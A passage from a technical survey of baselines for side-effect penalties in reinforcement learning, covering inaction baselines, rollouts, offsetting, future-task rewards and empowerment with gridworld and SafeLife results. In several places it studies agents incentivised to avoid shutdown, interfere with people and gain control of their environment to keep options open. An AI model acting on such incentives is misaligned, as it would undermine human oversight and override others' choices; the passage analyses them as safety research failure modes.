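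The designer also has to describe the rewarded result correctly. Krakovna and colleagues mentioned rewarding either states with an intact vase or states with the vase off the belt. These rewards are equivalent in a gridworld where the vase can break only at the end of the belt, but they can differ elsewhere. If the agent can drop the vase on the floor, a broken vase there is off the belt and also closer to the baseline than an intact one. Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is only 0.1 per step. Under the off-belt reward, the agent then earns 15 · (1 − 0.1) = 13.5 by smashing the vase, against 7.5 for keeping it whole.

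Krakovna and colleagues argued for this repair without testing it, as none of the gridworlds in their 2020 experiments measured offsetting. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections a year later. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for harm. Suppose the only safe place for the vase is in front of an emergency exit, and blocking the exit adds 0.4 per step to the penalty. The agent still gains 0.1 per step on balance, so it leaves the vase there for the rest of the episode.

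Lindner and colleagues also pointed out that many tasks have no completed state. A robot that keeps an office tidy collects its reward bit by bit, and there is no finished result for the designer to reward. Their last objection was the incentive to avoid shutdown, worth 0.5 per remaining step in the illustration. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline.

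### Restarting the baseline after a reward

A designer who cannot reward the lasting result can change the baseline instead. Whenever a task reward arrives, the simulation of inaction starts afresh from the state the agent is in at that moment. It then runs forward one noop at a time, as before. (If the designer simply froze the rewarded state and used it as the baseline, the agent would again have a reason to stop other people's later changes.)

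In the illustration, the agent receives the reward of 50 when it takes the vase off the belt. From then on, the baseline contains an intact vase, because an agent that does nothing after the rescue leaves the vase where it is. Keeping the vase off the belt therefore incurs no penalty, and the agent ends with the full 50. If the agent puts the vase back and it breaks after two steps, the broken vase deviates from the baseline. The agent then loses 0.5 for each of the remaining 13 steps and ends with at most 43.5.

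This repair does not change the reward's size, but it requires rewards to be sparse, arriving only when the agent has achieved something that should last. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards for progress that help an agent learn. If the robot gets a shaping reward for moving the chair out of the way, the moved chair becomes part of the baseline, and the robot has no reason to put it back. If a reward arrives at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise inaction baseline. For the same reason, a designer cannot usefully combine restarts with a reward for every step on which the vase is intact.

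Sparse rewards do not remove the difficulty entirely. When the baseline restarts, it includes everything the agent has done so far, including the changes it made to reach its goal. If the robot hands over the book before it has put the chair back, the moved chair becomes part of the new baseline along with the delivered book. The penalty can miss delayed harm in the same way. To prevent this, the designer has to add inaction rollouts when the baseline restarts and when the episode ends, so that the agent is penalized for the later effects of what it has already done.

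### Charging only for the final state

Another kind of penalty weakens the incentive without changing the reward or the baseline. *All’s Well That Ends Well* (2022) proves that the total size of its distance-impact penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. As Naiff and Goel present it, the penalty at each step is the change in deviation since the step before:

γ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

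When the agent discounts these terms and sums them over T steps, each intermediate deviation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the agent starts at the baseline, only γᵀ · d(s_T; s′_T) remains.

The agent then receives the penalty for an intact vase once, at the end, instead of 15 times. With γ = 1 and the initial inaction baseline, keeping the vase yields 49.5 and putting it back yields 50. The gain from breaking the vase falls from 6.5 to 0.5, so a modest penalty for moving would outweigh it. In a gridworld with no movement penalty, the agent would still put the vase back.

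### The loss of the Markov property

The initial inaction baseline is also awkward to use with standard learning methods because its penalty lacks the Markov property, meaning that the agent's current state and action are not enough to compute it. The starting-state baseline avoids this problem because it is the same at every step. A stepwise comparison avoids it too, because it needs only the state in which the agent acts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still uses a comparison of this kind, between each action and a baseline action in the same state.

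The initial inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed. Suppose the agent stands beside the belt with the rescued vase. Early in the episode, the vase in the baseline is still whole and moving along the belt, but later it is broken. The same state therefore carries different penalties at different times, and a table with one value for each pair of state and action cannot record both. The designer can add the step count to the state, but the table for a 20-step episode then needs up to 20 times as many entries. With restarts, the agent would also need a record of the last rewarded state.

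One suggested fix is to simulate inaction from the starting state, pick one state from that simulation at random, and use it as the baseline throughout. This requires a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, but not of its other actions. It also loses the protection against interference incentives that came from comparing states at the same time step. If the state picked in Sushi comes from before the customer eats, the baseline contains an uneaten dish, and the agent again has an incentive to take the dish away.

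The other fix is to compute a single penalty at the start of the episode by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction. The designer could draw a random number N, simulate both for N steps and compare the resulting states. This again compares states at the same time step, but the designer now needs a model of every action the agent might take. The agent also still has an incentive to return the vase. If N is equally likely to be any of the 15 steps after the rescue, a plan that keeps the vase differs from inaction at all 15, while a plan that breaks it after two steps differs at only two. The task reward still has to outweigh the extra penalty for keeping the vase.

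## What does comparing one step at a time fix, and what does it miss?

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids the step-counting that makes initial inaction awkward to use. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) designed it to penalize an agent once for each action and never for doing nothing. This removes the incentives behind both faults in the conveyor-belt gridworlds. But because the agent is penalized for a change only when it acts, the penalty can miss harm that arrives later.

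### One charge for each action

In the illustration of the rescued vase, the agent earned 50 and then lost 0.5 at each of 15 steps. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 0.5 when it lifts the vase off the belt, because doing nothing at that step would have left the vase there. At the next step, the comparison starts with the vase already safe. Doing nothing for one step would keep it safe, so an agent that stands still matches the baseline, loses nothing more, and finishes with 49.5.

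Returning the vase is a separate action with its own penalty. If that penalty is also 0.5, the agent finishes with 49. Returning the vase doesn't cancel the penalty for rescuing it, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue.

Because standing by is free, the agent also has no incentive to take the customer's sushi.

The agent is penalized for each action separately, so its total penalty depends on its route as well as on where it ends up. If the measure counts all changes, a robot that moves a chair aside and then puts it back is penalized for both moves, even though the room ends up as it was. A robot that moves the chair and leaves it in the way is penalized for only one.

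### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole and in the air. At each later step, the agent does nothing, and the comparison starts from a vase that is already falling. The vase therefore hits the ground in the baseline too, and the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

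How much the penalty misses depends on the deviation measure. If the agent drops a vase that nobody can catch, a reachability measure registers the loss as soon as the agent lets go, because no later action can save the vase. The penalty misses more when the agent could still prevent the harm. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt can take it off again at the next step, so it has lost almost no options yet. It then stands still, without penalty, until the vase falls off the end.

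An inaction rollout solves much of this problem. After each action, the designer simulates a run of noops from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares the two. The vase falls and breaks in the first simulation but stays in the agent's hands in the second, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage at the step when it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later time step, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead took a weighted average over all later steps, in the 2019 revision of their 2018 paper. For one source of value V, such as the reachability of a particular state, the rollout value of a state s is

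RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(s⁽ᵏ⁾)

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k noops from s. The deviation measure then compares the rollout values of the actual state and the baseline state in place of their immediate values.

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, with γ = 0.9, and the vase breaks three steps after the state that follows the drop. That state has a rollout value of 0.1 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271, and the baseline state has a rollout value of 1, so the measured loss is 0.729. A single comparison two steps ahead would give a loss of 0, and one five steps ahead would give 1. The average counts every delayed effect but gives distant ones little weight. If the vase took 30 steps to break, the loss would be only about 0.04.

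Rollouts can also penalize an agent for harm it was never going to cause. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that the simulated agent takes one action and then does nothing. For example, an agent that jumps cannot prepare for its landing in the simulation, even if it would land well in reality. They suggested that later work replace the inaction policy in the simulation with another, such as the policy the agent is actually following.

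### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that rollouts still miss some delayed effects. In their example, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

The table shows two plans under a stepwise baseline with rollouts. For simplicity, the deviation is 1 if the vase ends up broken in only one of the two simulations, and 0 otherwise.

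| Step | Plan that leaves the door open | Deviation | Plan that closes the door | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the door and steps out | 1 | Opens the door and steps out | 1 |
| 2 | Waits while the wind breaks the vase | 0 | Closes the door | 0 if only losses count, 1 if all changes count |
| 3 | Walks to the store | 0 | Walks to the store | 0 |

At step 1, the vase ends up broken in the simulation that starts from the open doorway and whole in the one that starts inside the house, so the agent is penalized immediately, whatever it plans to do next. At step 2, the comparison starts from the open doorway, where doing nothing leads to a broken vase. Leaving the door open is therefore the default and adds no penalty. Closing it doesn't reduce the agent's penalty, and if the measure counts all changes, the agent is penalized a second time for saving the vase.

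With the initial inaction baseline, the agent compares its situation with a world in which it never left the house and the vase is intact. Leaving the door open gives a deviation of 1 at steps 2 and 3, and closing it gives none. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline policy from the start of the episode. Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting, but the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both desirable and undesirable offsetting.

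The rollout policy that Lindner and colleagues proposed would help here. If the simulation follows the agent's actual plan, the plan that closes the door has a deviation of 0 at step 1, and the plan that leaves it open has a deviation of 1. But this works only if the agent commits to the whole plan in advance. An agent that reconsiders at step 2 still gains nothing by closing the door.

### The red light

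Krakovna has also described a case in which the agent's momentum causes the harm. The agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B and is rewarded on arrival. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way.

- **The car is parked at A.** If the agent accelerates and then does nothing, the car keeps a constant speed, runs the light and hits the pedestrian. If it stays parked, the pedestrian crosses safely. The agent pays for the collision when it accelerates.
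- **The car is moving toward the light.** Doing nothing now leads to the collision, so the agent pays nothing more for driving on. Braking departs from the default, and the agent would probably lose reward for it.
- **The car has stopped at the light.** The agent has to accelerate again to reach B, which is one more action that the penalty may count.

A higher β would not make the agent brake. The penalty for accelerating is the same whether or not the agent stops at the light, so raising β makes the whole trip less attractive until the agent prefers to stay parked. At any lower β, the agent drives and has no reason to stop. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a parked car and an unharmed pedestrian, which gives the agent a reason to brake.

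One reader took the example to show that the agent needs to know which outcomes matter, since killing a pedestrian is bad and startling a pigeon off the road is harmless. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure is supposed to distinguish between the two. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to prevent either outcome once the car is moving.

### When doing nothing causes a crash

When the driver accelerates on a straight road, doing nothing becomes harmful by default. On a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost every point. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drives along such a road with coffee on board. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill the coffee, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it while driving normally.

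A measure that counts all changes can even give the agent an incentive to spill the coffee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's attainable utility is 1 if it stays on the road with the coffee upright, 0.9 if it stays on the road but spills the coffee, and 0 if it crashes. The baseline is the crash, so careful driving deviates from it by 1, and spilling the coffee reduces the deviation to 0.9. This measure also penalizes the agent at every bend for keeping the car on the road. A measure that counts only losses gives 0 with or without the spill, so it neither rewards nor discourages spilling.

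Krakovna and colleagues suggested a baseline policy that follows the road, but noted that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the particular task. Another suggestion is to train a simple policy to represent what normally happens and use it in place of the noop at each step, though both approaches require someone to decide what counts as normal.

Lindner and colleagues concluded that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction often does not. Inaction may be safe for a cleaning robot, which can stop where it is, but it is unsafe for a system that has to keep control of something, such as one driving a car on a highway. They considered the stepwise baseline particularly exposed to this problem, because it is based on what would happen if the agent stopped acting now, in the middle of the task. Experts could write a policy known to be safe, but this takes time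 and is not always possible. They thought researchers would have to solve this problem before anyone could use impact penalties for continuous control.

Krakovna and colleagues do not require the baseline to be safe, but the winding road is a difficult case whether or not one requires this. The baseline there is the crash that would happen if the agent stopped steering, which is a bad standard of safety. Comparing against the crash also means the penalty misses a spill that the agent caused.

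Starting the comparison earlier changes what inaction means. In a discussion of the impact one driver has on another, Krakovna observed that the initial inaction baseline compares the other driver's behavior with never having left the garage, rather than with falling asleep at the wheel. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked how to decide when that inaction begins. The start of the episode is an obvious choice in reinforcement learning, but a person's life has no episodes. He also noted that the roads would always be empty under this baseline, so a driver would constantly feel the impact of being unable to go 120 miles an hour.

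Shah preferred to compare an event with what a person had expected, but he offered this as an account of what people mean by impact, not as a penalty design. Krakovna replied that this is also a counterfactual and requires a lot of information from the person. People may not have a single expectation, since someone can be surprised by a friend's behavior and also feel that they should have seen it coming. Krakovna considered it an open question whether any baseline could meet all the sensible criteria. Shah wondered whether a natural baseline exists. He thought the start of an episode was a good enough baseline for current reinforcement learning, but he expected the field to stop relying on episodes eventually.

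### Inconsistency over time

Stuart Armstrong also found that when the deviation measure is attainable utility, the stepwise baseline can make an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Someone could exploit this by taking reward from the agent in return for a restriction that benefits nobody.

In his example, a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay still. It earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot stands on a red button. When the robot is n steps from the red button, its attainable utility is γⁿ, so every step toward or away from the button incurs a penalty.

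The robot has two routes to the blue button, and both start and end seven steps from the red button. The short route takes 8 steps and passes within three steps of the red button. The long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps away from it. The penalties telescope along each half of a route, so they total 2(γ³ − γ⁷) for the short route and 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) for the long one.

Suppose the robot can ban itself from moving south for a number of turns, with no loss beyond the impact penalty. It needs that move to reach the red button. If the ban means it cannot get there for T turns, the robot receives a single penalty of γ⁷ − γᵀ. It can then walk the short route without further penalty, because wherever it stands, it would have to wait for the ban to end before pressing the red button.

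The table shows this calculation for the illustrative values γ = 0.8, r = 10 and T = 20. The penalty weight is 1, and penalties are summed without discounting.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 1.68 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Long route | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Ban, then short route | 1.68 | 0.20 | 1.48 |

The robot would give up as much as 0.41 for the ban, although it was never going to press the red button. The ban still matters because it changes what the robot could have done, and the penalty depends on that.

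A penalty that depends only on the current state and action normally produces consistent plans, but the example leaves the ban out of the state. If a designer adds a variable that records whether the ban is in force, the robot plans consistently. However, its penalty now depends on that variable, so it still has a reason to seek the ban.

Armstrong argued that the starting-state and initial inaction baselines have the same fault. In his grid, the comparison robot stays at the starting square under either baseline, seven steps from the red button. At a distance of n steps, the real robot therefore loses |γⁿ − γ⁷| at every step. It would do better if it could ensure that reaching the button always took at least seven turns. Changing the baseline does not remove this incentive for the robot to restrict itself, which comes from measuring impact by what the agent can do. One reply to Armstrong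 said such restrictions may sometimes be welcome, if they lead an agent to gain abilities only in the narrow area its task requires.

### Swapping baselines in the gridworlds

The best direct evidence for the stepwise baseline is the 2019 experiment by Turner and colleagues, which changed one design choice at a time across five gridworlds. In Options, the agent should not push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it should not bump into a pacing person. Correction is the off-switch test, Offset is the vase rescue, and Interference is the pallet moving toward a person.

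Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent observed a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters deducted 2 from its score, but the agent did not observe this penalty. The attainable utility agents used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and a λ of 0.67.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
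| Stepwise inaction, without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Initial inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Only the full design passed every test. The agents with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines differed from it only in the baseline, so we can attribute the failures in Offset and Interference to that choice. The comparison with the agent without rollouts is less clean, because that agent learned by trial and error while the others planned with a perfect model. Still, its failure in Correction is what we would expect from comparing one step at a time.

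Relative reachability did worse here with an initial inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on all changes, but they did not run that version. Krakovna and colleagues found that it passed their Sushi, Vase and Box tests with a stepwise baseline. They had no off-switch result for that combination because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment, and the off-switch gridworld is not deterministic.

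None of these gridworlds has a case like the open door, where the agent must take a harmful step to do its task and should then undo it. So the perfect scores are evidence about interference, unwanted offsetting and shutdown, but not about the delayed effects that rollouts miss.

### A larger test in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test environment. They judged that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come to life, survive or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells. The eight squares around the agent don't change on their own, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close.

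*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility there on four tasks. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward, because random auxiliary reward functions over the full grid would have been too hard to learn. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximize it and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty in place. On one of the harder tasks, every method got an extra million steps.

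The training penalty used a stepwise baseline, comparing each action with a single noop, without rollouts. The side-effect score used something close to an initial inaction baseline. The experimenters ran the world without the agent for the length of the episode and measured how much the green cells in the agent's run differed from that outcome. An agent that left all green cells alone scored 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

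One comparison agent used the same learning algorithm as this agent but had no penalty. Another used the starting state as its baseline and lost reward for each cell that differed from its initial value. In the table, "build" tasks reward the agent for maintaining gray cells in marked areas, and the "remove" task rewards it for destroying red cells.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
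|---|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than attainable utility |
| Remove, easy | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects than attainable utility, less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than attainable utility, less reward |
| Build, with random spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, the patterns stay still unless the agent disturbs them. The starting state is nearly the same as the state the world would reach without the agent, and a penalty on distance from the starting state tracks the score closely. In the last task, spawners keep creating yellow cells at random, so the world drifts from its starting state whatever the agent does. The agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically and rarely completed any of its task.

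This fits the gridworld results, but those results don't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalized agents also used different deviation measures. No agent combined attainable utility with the starting-state or initial inaction baseline. The experimenters evaluated the agents on the same eight grids used in each training run, and results varied depending on the grids. In a separate sweep on the easy build task, side effects tended to increase with the number of grids.

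The one-step comparison also has a limit that did not show up in the gridworlds because they were too small. Turner and colleagues noted that an agent may affect distant parts of the world that have no bearing on its auxiliary values. If the agent breaks a vase on the other side of the planet that it could never have used for anything, the penalty does not count the damage. They also noted that some environments have no noop to compare with.

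In 2021, Lindner and colleagues raised a more general concern about chaotic environments. If small movements change everything that follows, almost any action leads to a future very different from inaction. A large λ then keeps the agent from acting at all, while a small λ permits real harm along with harmless disturbance. Better prediction makes the problem worse because a more capable agent foresees more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular futures, but they knew of no method that had done this.

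The SafeLife agent had a workable range of λ, at least on the easy build task. With a final λ of 0.1, it earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward in the sweep, with just over half the side effects. It became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces this tuning with a procedure that adjusts λ while the system runs. The procedure uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping an error rate near a chosen target, and it offers guarantees about how often undesirable outcomes occur over the long run. The designer can also compare actions using arbitrary scoring functions instead of learned action values, so the method no longer depends on reinforcement learning. However, the designer still has to specify the baseline action. On the winding road, adjusting λ would change the size of the penalty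 for differing from the baseline, but the baseline would still be a crash.

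## Does keeping options open require a baseline?

Every penalty so far has compared the world with a baseline that someone had to choose. A designer can reward an agent for keeping options open without choosing a baseline, because counting the available options requires no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues worked out such a reward in 2020, found that it made the agent interfere, and added a baseline policy to stop the interference.

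### A reward for tasks not yet assigned

In her AXRP interview, Krakovna explained the idea by asking why side effects matter. Breaking a vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. If nobody were going to use the room after the robot crossed it, the broken vase would make no difference.

The agent therefore has a current task and, after it, one more task that it does not yet know. Nobody resets the room in between. Each possible future task i consists of reaching one goal state, which pays 1. A prior F(i) gives the probability that task i comes next, and Krakovna and colleagues made it uniform, so every state is equally likely to be the next goal. The value Vᵢ(s) of task i from state s is the reachability of its goal, discounted by γ. The agent's auxiliary reward is

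r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

where D(s) is 1 in a state that ends the current task and 1 − γ in any other. The factor 1 − γ comes from treating γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

Krakovna and colleagues defended using single goal states to represent everything people might want, arguing that more complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that leaves each of two vases intact can also do a task that needs both.

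The formula doesn't include a default course of action, but the prior can reintroduce a baseline. If F puts all its weight on the starting state, the agent earns its reward only for being able to return there.

### Why this reward leads to interference

The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can describe in terms of the sushi. In x₀ the dish is uneaten, and in x₁ the customer has eaten it. By default the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and never back, but the agent can act to keep the world in x₀.

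From x₀, the agent can complete the task whose goal is x₀ immediately and the task whose goal is x₁ one step later, so the two tasks have values 1 and γ. From x₁, the values are 0 and 1. With no reward for the current task, the two courses of action are worth

- following the default: r_aux(x₀) + γβ · F(1)
- staying in x₀: r_aux(x₀) + γβ · (F(0) + γF(1))

Staying is better whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). The left side is what the agent gains by keeping the uneaten dish available, and the right side is what it loses because the other goal is one step further away.

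With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a uniform prior, following the default is worth 0.545 and staying is worth 0.95. Following the default would be worth more only if the prior gave the eaten dish a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. With γ = 0.99, the probability would have to be above 99%. A designer could write such a prior only if they already knew that the dish was there for someone to eat.

Krakovna asked AXRP to add a warning that an agent with an interference incentive may try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options.

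### The reference agent

The repair adds a second, imaginary agent. After T steps of the current task, the designer runs the baseline policy from the starting state for the same T steps. If that policy is to do nothing, the result is the initial inaction baseline. A reference agent then sets out on the future task from there, while the real agent sets out from the actual state. Whichever reaches the goal first has to wait, and the reward comes only when both have arrived. If the agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth

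γ^max(n, n′)

If γ = 0.9 and the reference agent needs five steps to reach the goal, the real agent gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, whether it needs three steps or five. If it needs eight, it gets about 0.43. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the real agent gets nothing, however easily it could reach the goal itself.

In the sushi example, the reference agent is in x₁ from the first step onward and cannot do any task that needs the uneaten dish, so preserving the dish earns nothing. Staying in x₀ is now worth 0.5, while following the default is still worth 0.545.

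Krakovna and colleagues proved that this avoids an interference incentive in any deterministic environment, for any prior over tasks. Because γ is below 1 and max(n, n′) is at least n′, γ^max(n, n′) never exceeds γ^n′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent when the future task begins, so its n equals n′ and it gets the full γ^n′ for every task at every step. No other policy can therefore earn more total auxiliary reward.

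In a deterministic world, the repaired reward also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only. The reward equals γ^n′ minus the loss in reachability, and the agent cannot influence γ^n′. The two methods should therefore have the same faults, including the incentive to undo useful work and the failure to discourage disabling an off switch. The 2020 experiments did not test for either of these faults.

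Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the condition requires the default to be best when there is no task but does not rank the other policies. Once there is a task, the agent has to leave the default, and it may have to choose between a route that takes the sushi and one that doesn't. Krakovna agreed that this mattered and said she had not got far with defining the right incentives for that case.

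### What happened in the gridworlds

The Sushi gridworld tests this choice of route, so its results supplement the proof. The other gridworlds test for side effects. They include the Box gridworld and one with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins with an equal number of boxes in the way, and it can save time by pushing boxes into places where it cannot retrieve them. Coins vanish when the agent collects them, so the task always involves irreversible actions.

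The exact agents computed the value of future tasks separately for each state. The approximate agents used a neural network to estimate the value of trying to reach a given goal from a given state. Both kinds sampled ten possible future tasks at a time. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interference | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
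|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

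The baseline removed all interference by the exact agents and most interference by the approximate ones. It made no difference to side effects, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the baseline doesn't make them worse. In the gridworlds that test for side effects, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the baseline has no outside changes to filter out. A harder test would place an agent that could cause damage in a world where other things were also changing.

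To predict the default, the agents learned from experience what a noop does, and assumed that the state would stay the same wherever they had not yet tried one. Krakovna and colleagues report that an exact model gave similar results in these small worlds.

### The visitor and the vase

The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events, because it requires that an agent following the default always be in the same state as the reference agent. The published algorithm draws chance events separately for the two agents, so their states can differ. In the earlier example, the visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten may break it for one agent but not for the other.

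Even with a reference agent in place, the agent gains by keeping the visitor out. If we ignore delay, this incentive comes from future tasks that need a whole vase. If the agent stands by, each vase survives with probability 0.9, so both agents can do such a task with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent keeps the visitor out, its own vase always survives, and the probability rises to 0.9. Tasks that need a broken vase don't affect the comparison, since either agent could break a whole one.

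Averaging over the reference agent's possible worlds gives the same incentive. The unbroken vase has an average reachability of 0.9 across those worlds. An agent penalized for falling short of that average receives a penalty of 0.9 whenever the visitor breaks its vase, and no penalty if it keeps the visitor out.

If both worlds share the same random draw, the visitor breaks both vases or neither. The probability that both agents can do the task is then 0.9 whether or not the agent keeps the visitor out, so the agent has no reason to interfere. If the agent breaks the vase itself, the probability falls to 0. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggested requiring the baseline policy to be best for each possible outcome of the chance events.

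Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes, which would avoid the need for a shared draw. *SafeLife 1.0* uses a version of this idea to score side effects, sampling many possible end states with and without the agent's actions. Standing by matches the default 10% chance of a broken vase, and keeping the visitor out departs from it. But if the agent keeps every visitor out and then breaks the vase itself one time in ten, the probability of a broken vase is still 10%, so comparing only the vase's condition would miss both the interference and the damage.

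### What counts as the same random draw

Outside a simulation, someone has to work out how chance events would have turned out under a different action. Causal inference has a standard procedure for this, which *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) applies to the kind of decision problem used here. The next state is a function of the current state, the action and a hidden noise variable u. The procedure uses what actually happened to infer which values of u are likely, then replays the step with those values and a different action.

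The answer depends on how u enters the function, which observed frequencies do not determine. Suppose the visitor breaks the vase 10% of the time whether the agent stands by the door or by the window, and u is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Two different models predict these frequencies. In one, the vase breaks when u is below 0.1, wherever the agent stands. In the other, it breaks when u is below 0.1 if the agent is by the door, and when u is above 0.9 if the agent is by the window.

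Suppose the default is to stand by the door, and the vase breaks while the agent is by the window. Under one model the vase would have broken anyway, but under the other it would have survived, so the agent loses reward for the breakage.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, described this ambiguity for transitions between discrete states. They proposed a class of models in which the outcome changes only if the other action makes some alternative relatively more likely. Moving to the window changes no probabilities, so in these models the vase would have broken anyway. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) adopts the same restriction. The restriction is plausible, but it is the designer's assumption, and it would determine which accidents count against the agent.

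Even in a simulation, using the same seed in both worlds may not be enough. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that most simulators take random numbers from a single sequence. If the agent's action startles a cat, and the simulator uses one number to determine which way the cat runs, every later event gets a different number than in the baseline world. The visitor may then break one vase and not the other for no reason connected with the agent. To prevent this, the designer has to tie each random number to the event it determines.

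### Control over the future

Empowerment is another reward for keeping options open, and its formula contains neither a baseline nor a prior over tasks. It measures an agent's control over the future state as the maximum information that the agent's actions can carry about that state. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight states has 3 bits of empowerment.

Krakovna and colleagues expected an agent that maximizes empowerment to avoid irreversible damage but also to interfere. For example, an agent that can set a lamp on or off has 1 bit of control over it. If someone else then flips the switch one time in ten, the agent's control falls to about 0.53 bits. The agent can regain the full bit by keeping that person away from the lamp.

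Comparing with a baseline state would not be enough to fix this measure, because empowerment depends on how much control the agent has, not on which states it can reach. Suppose the agent can reach eight states from the baseline and eight different ones after acting. Its empowerment is 3 bits in both cases, so a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase and loses no reward when the vase breaks. Relative reachability avoids this problem by checking each state separately.

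### Whose options count

The future-task reward and empowerment both measured what the agent itself could do. The customer who eats the sushi has lost an option too, but has used it as they wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead rewarded an agent for how well others could expect to do after it had finished. At the end of its task, the agent receives an extra reward proportional to

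Σ P(V) · V(s)

where each V is a possible value function of someone else and P(V) is its probability. Taking the sushi would then cost the agent reward, provided that the distribution includes a customer who wants to eat it.

This reward also encourages the agent to help people beyond its task. To get an agent that only avoids harm, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed replacing V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This introduces a starting-state baseline, with the usual risk that the agent will prevent harm caused by others. The risk does not arise in their main setup, because nobody else acts until the agent has finished.

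An assistant can also maximize a person's empowerment. It does not need to know what the person wants, and researchers have proposed this as a way to avoid errors in inferring goals. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to a bystander when the assistant serves only one user. In their gridworlds, the user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. They don't compete, and both can stand on the goal square at once. The assistant knows neither person's goal.

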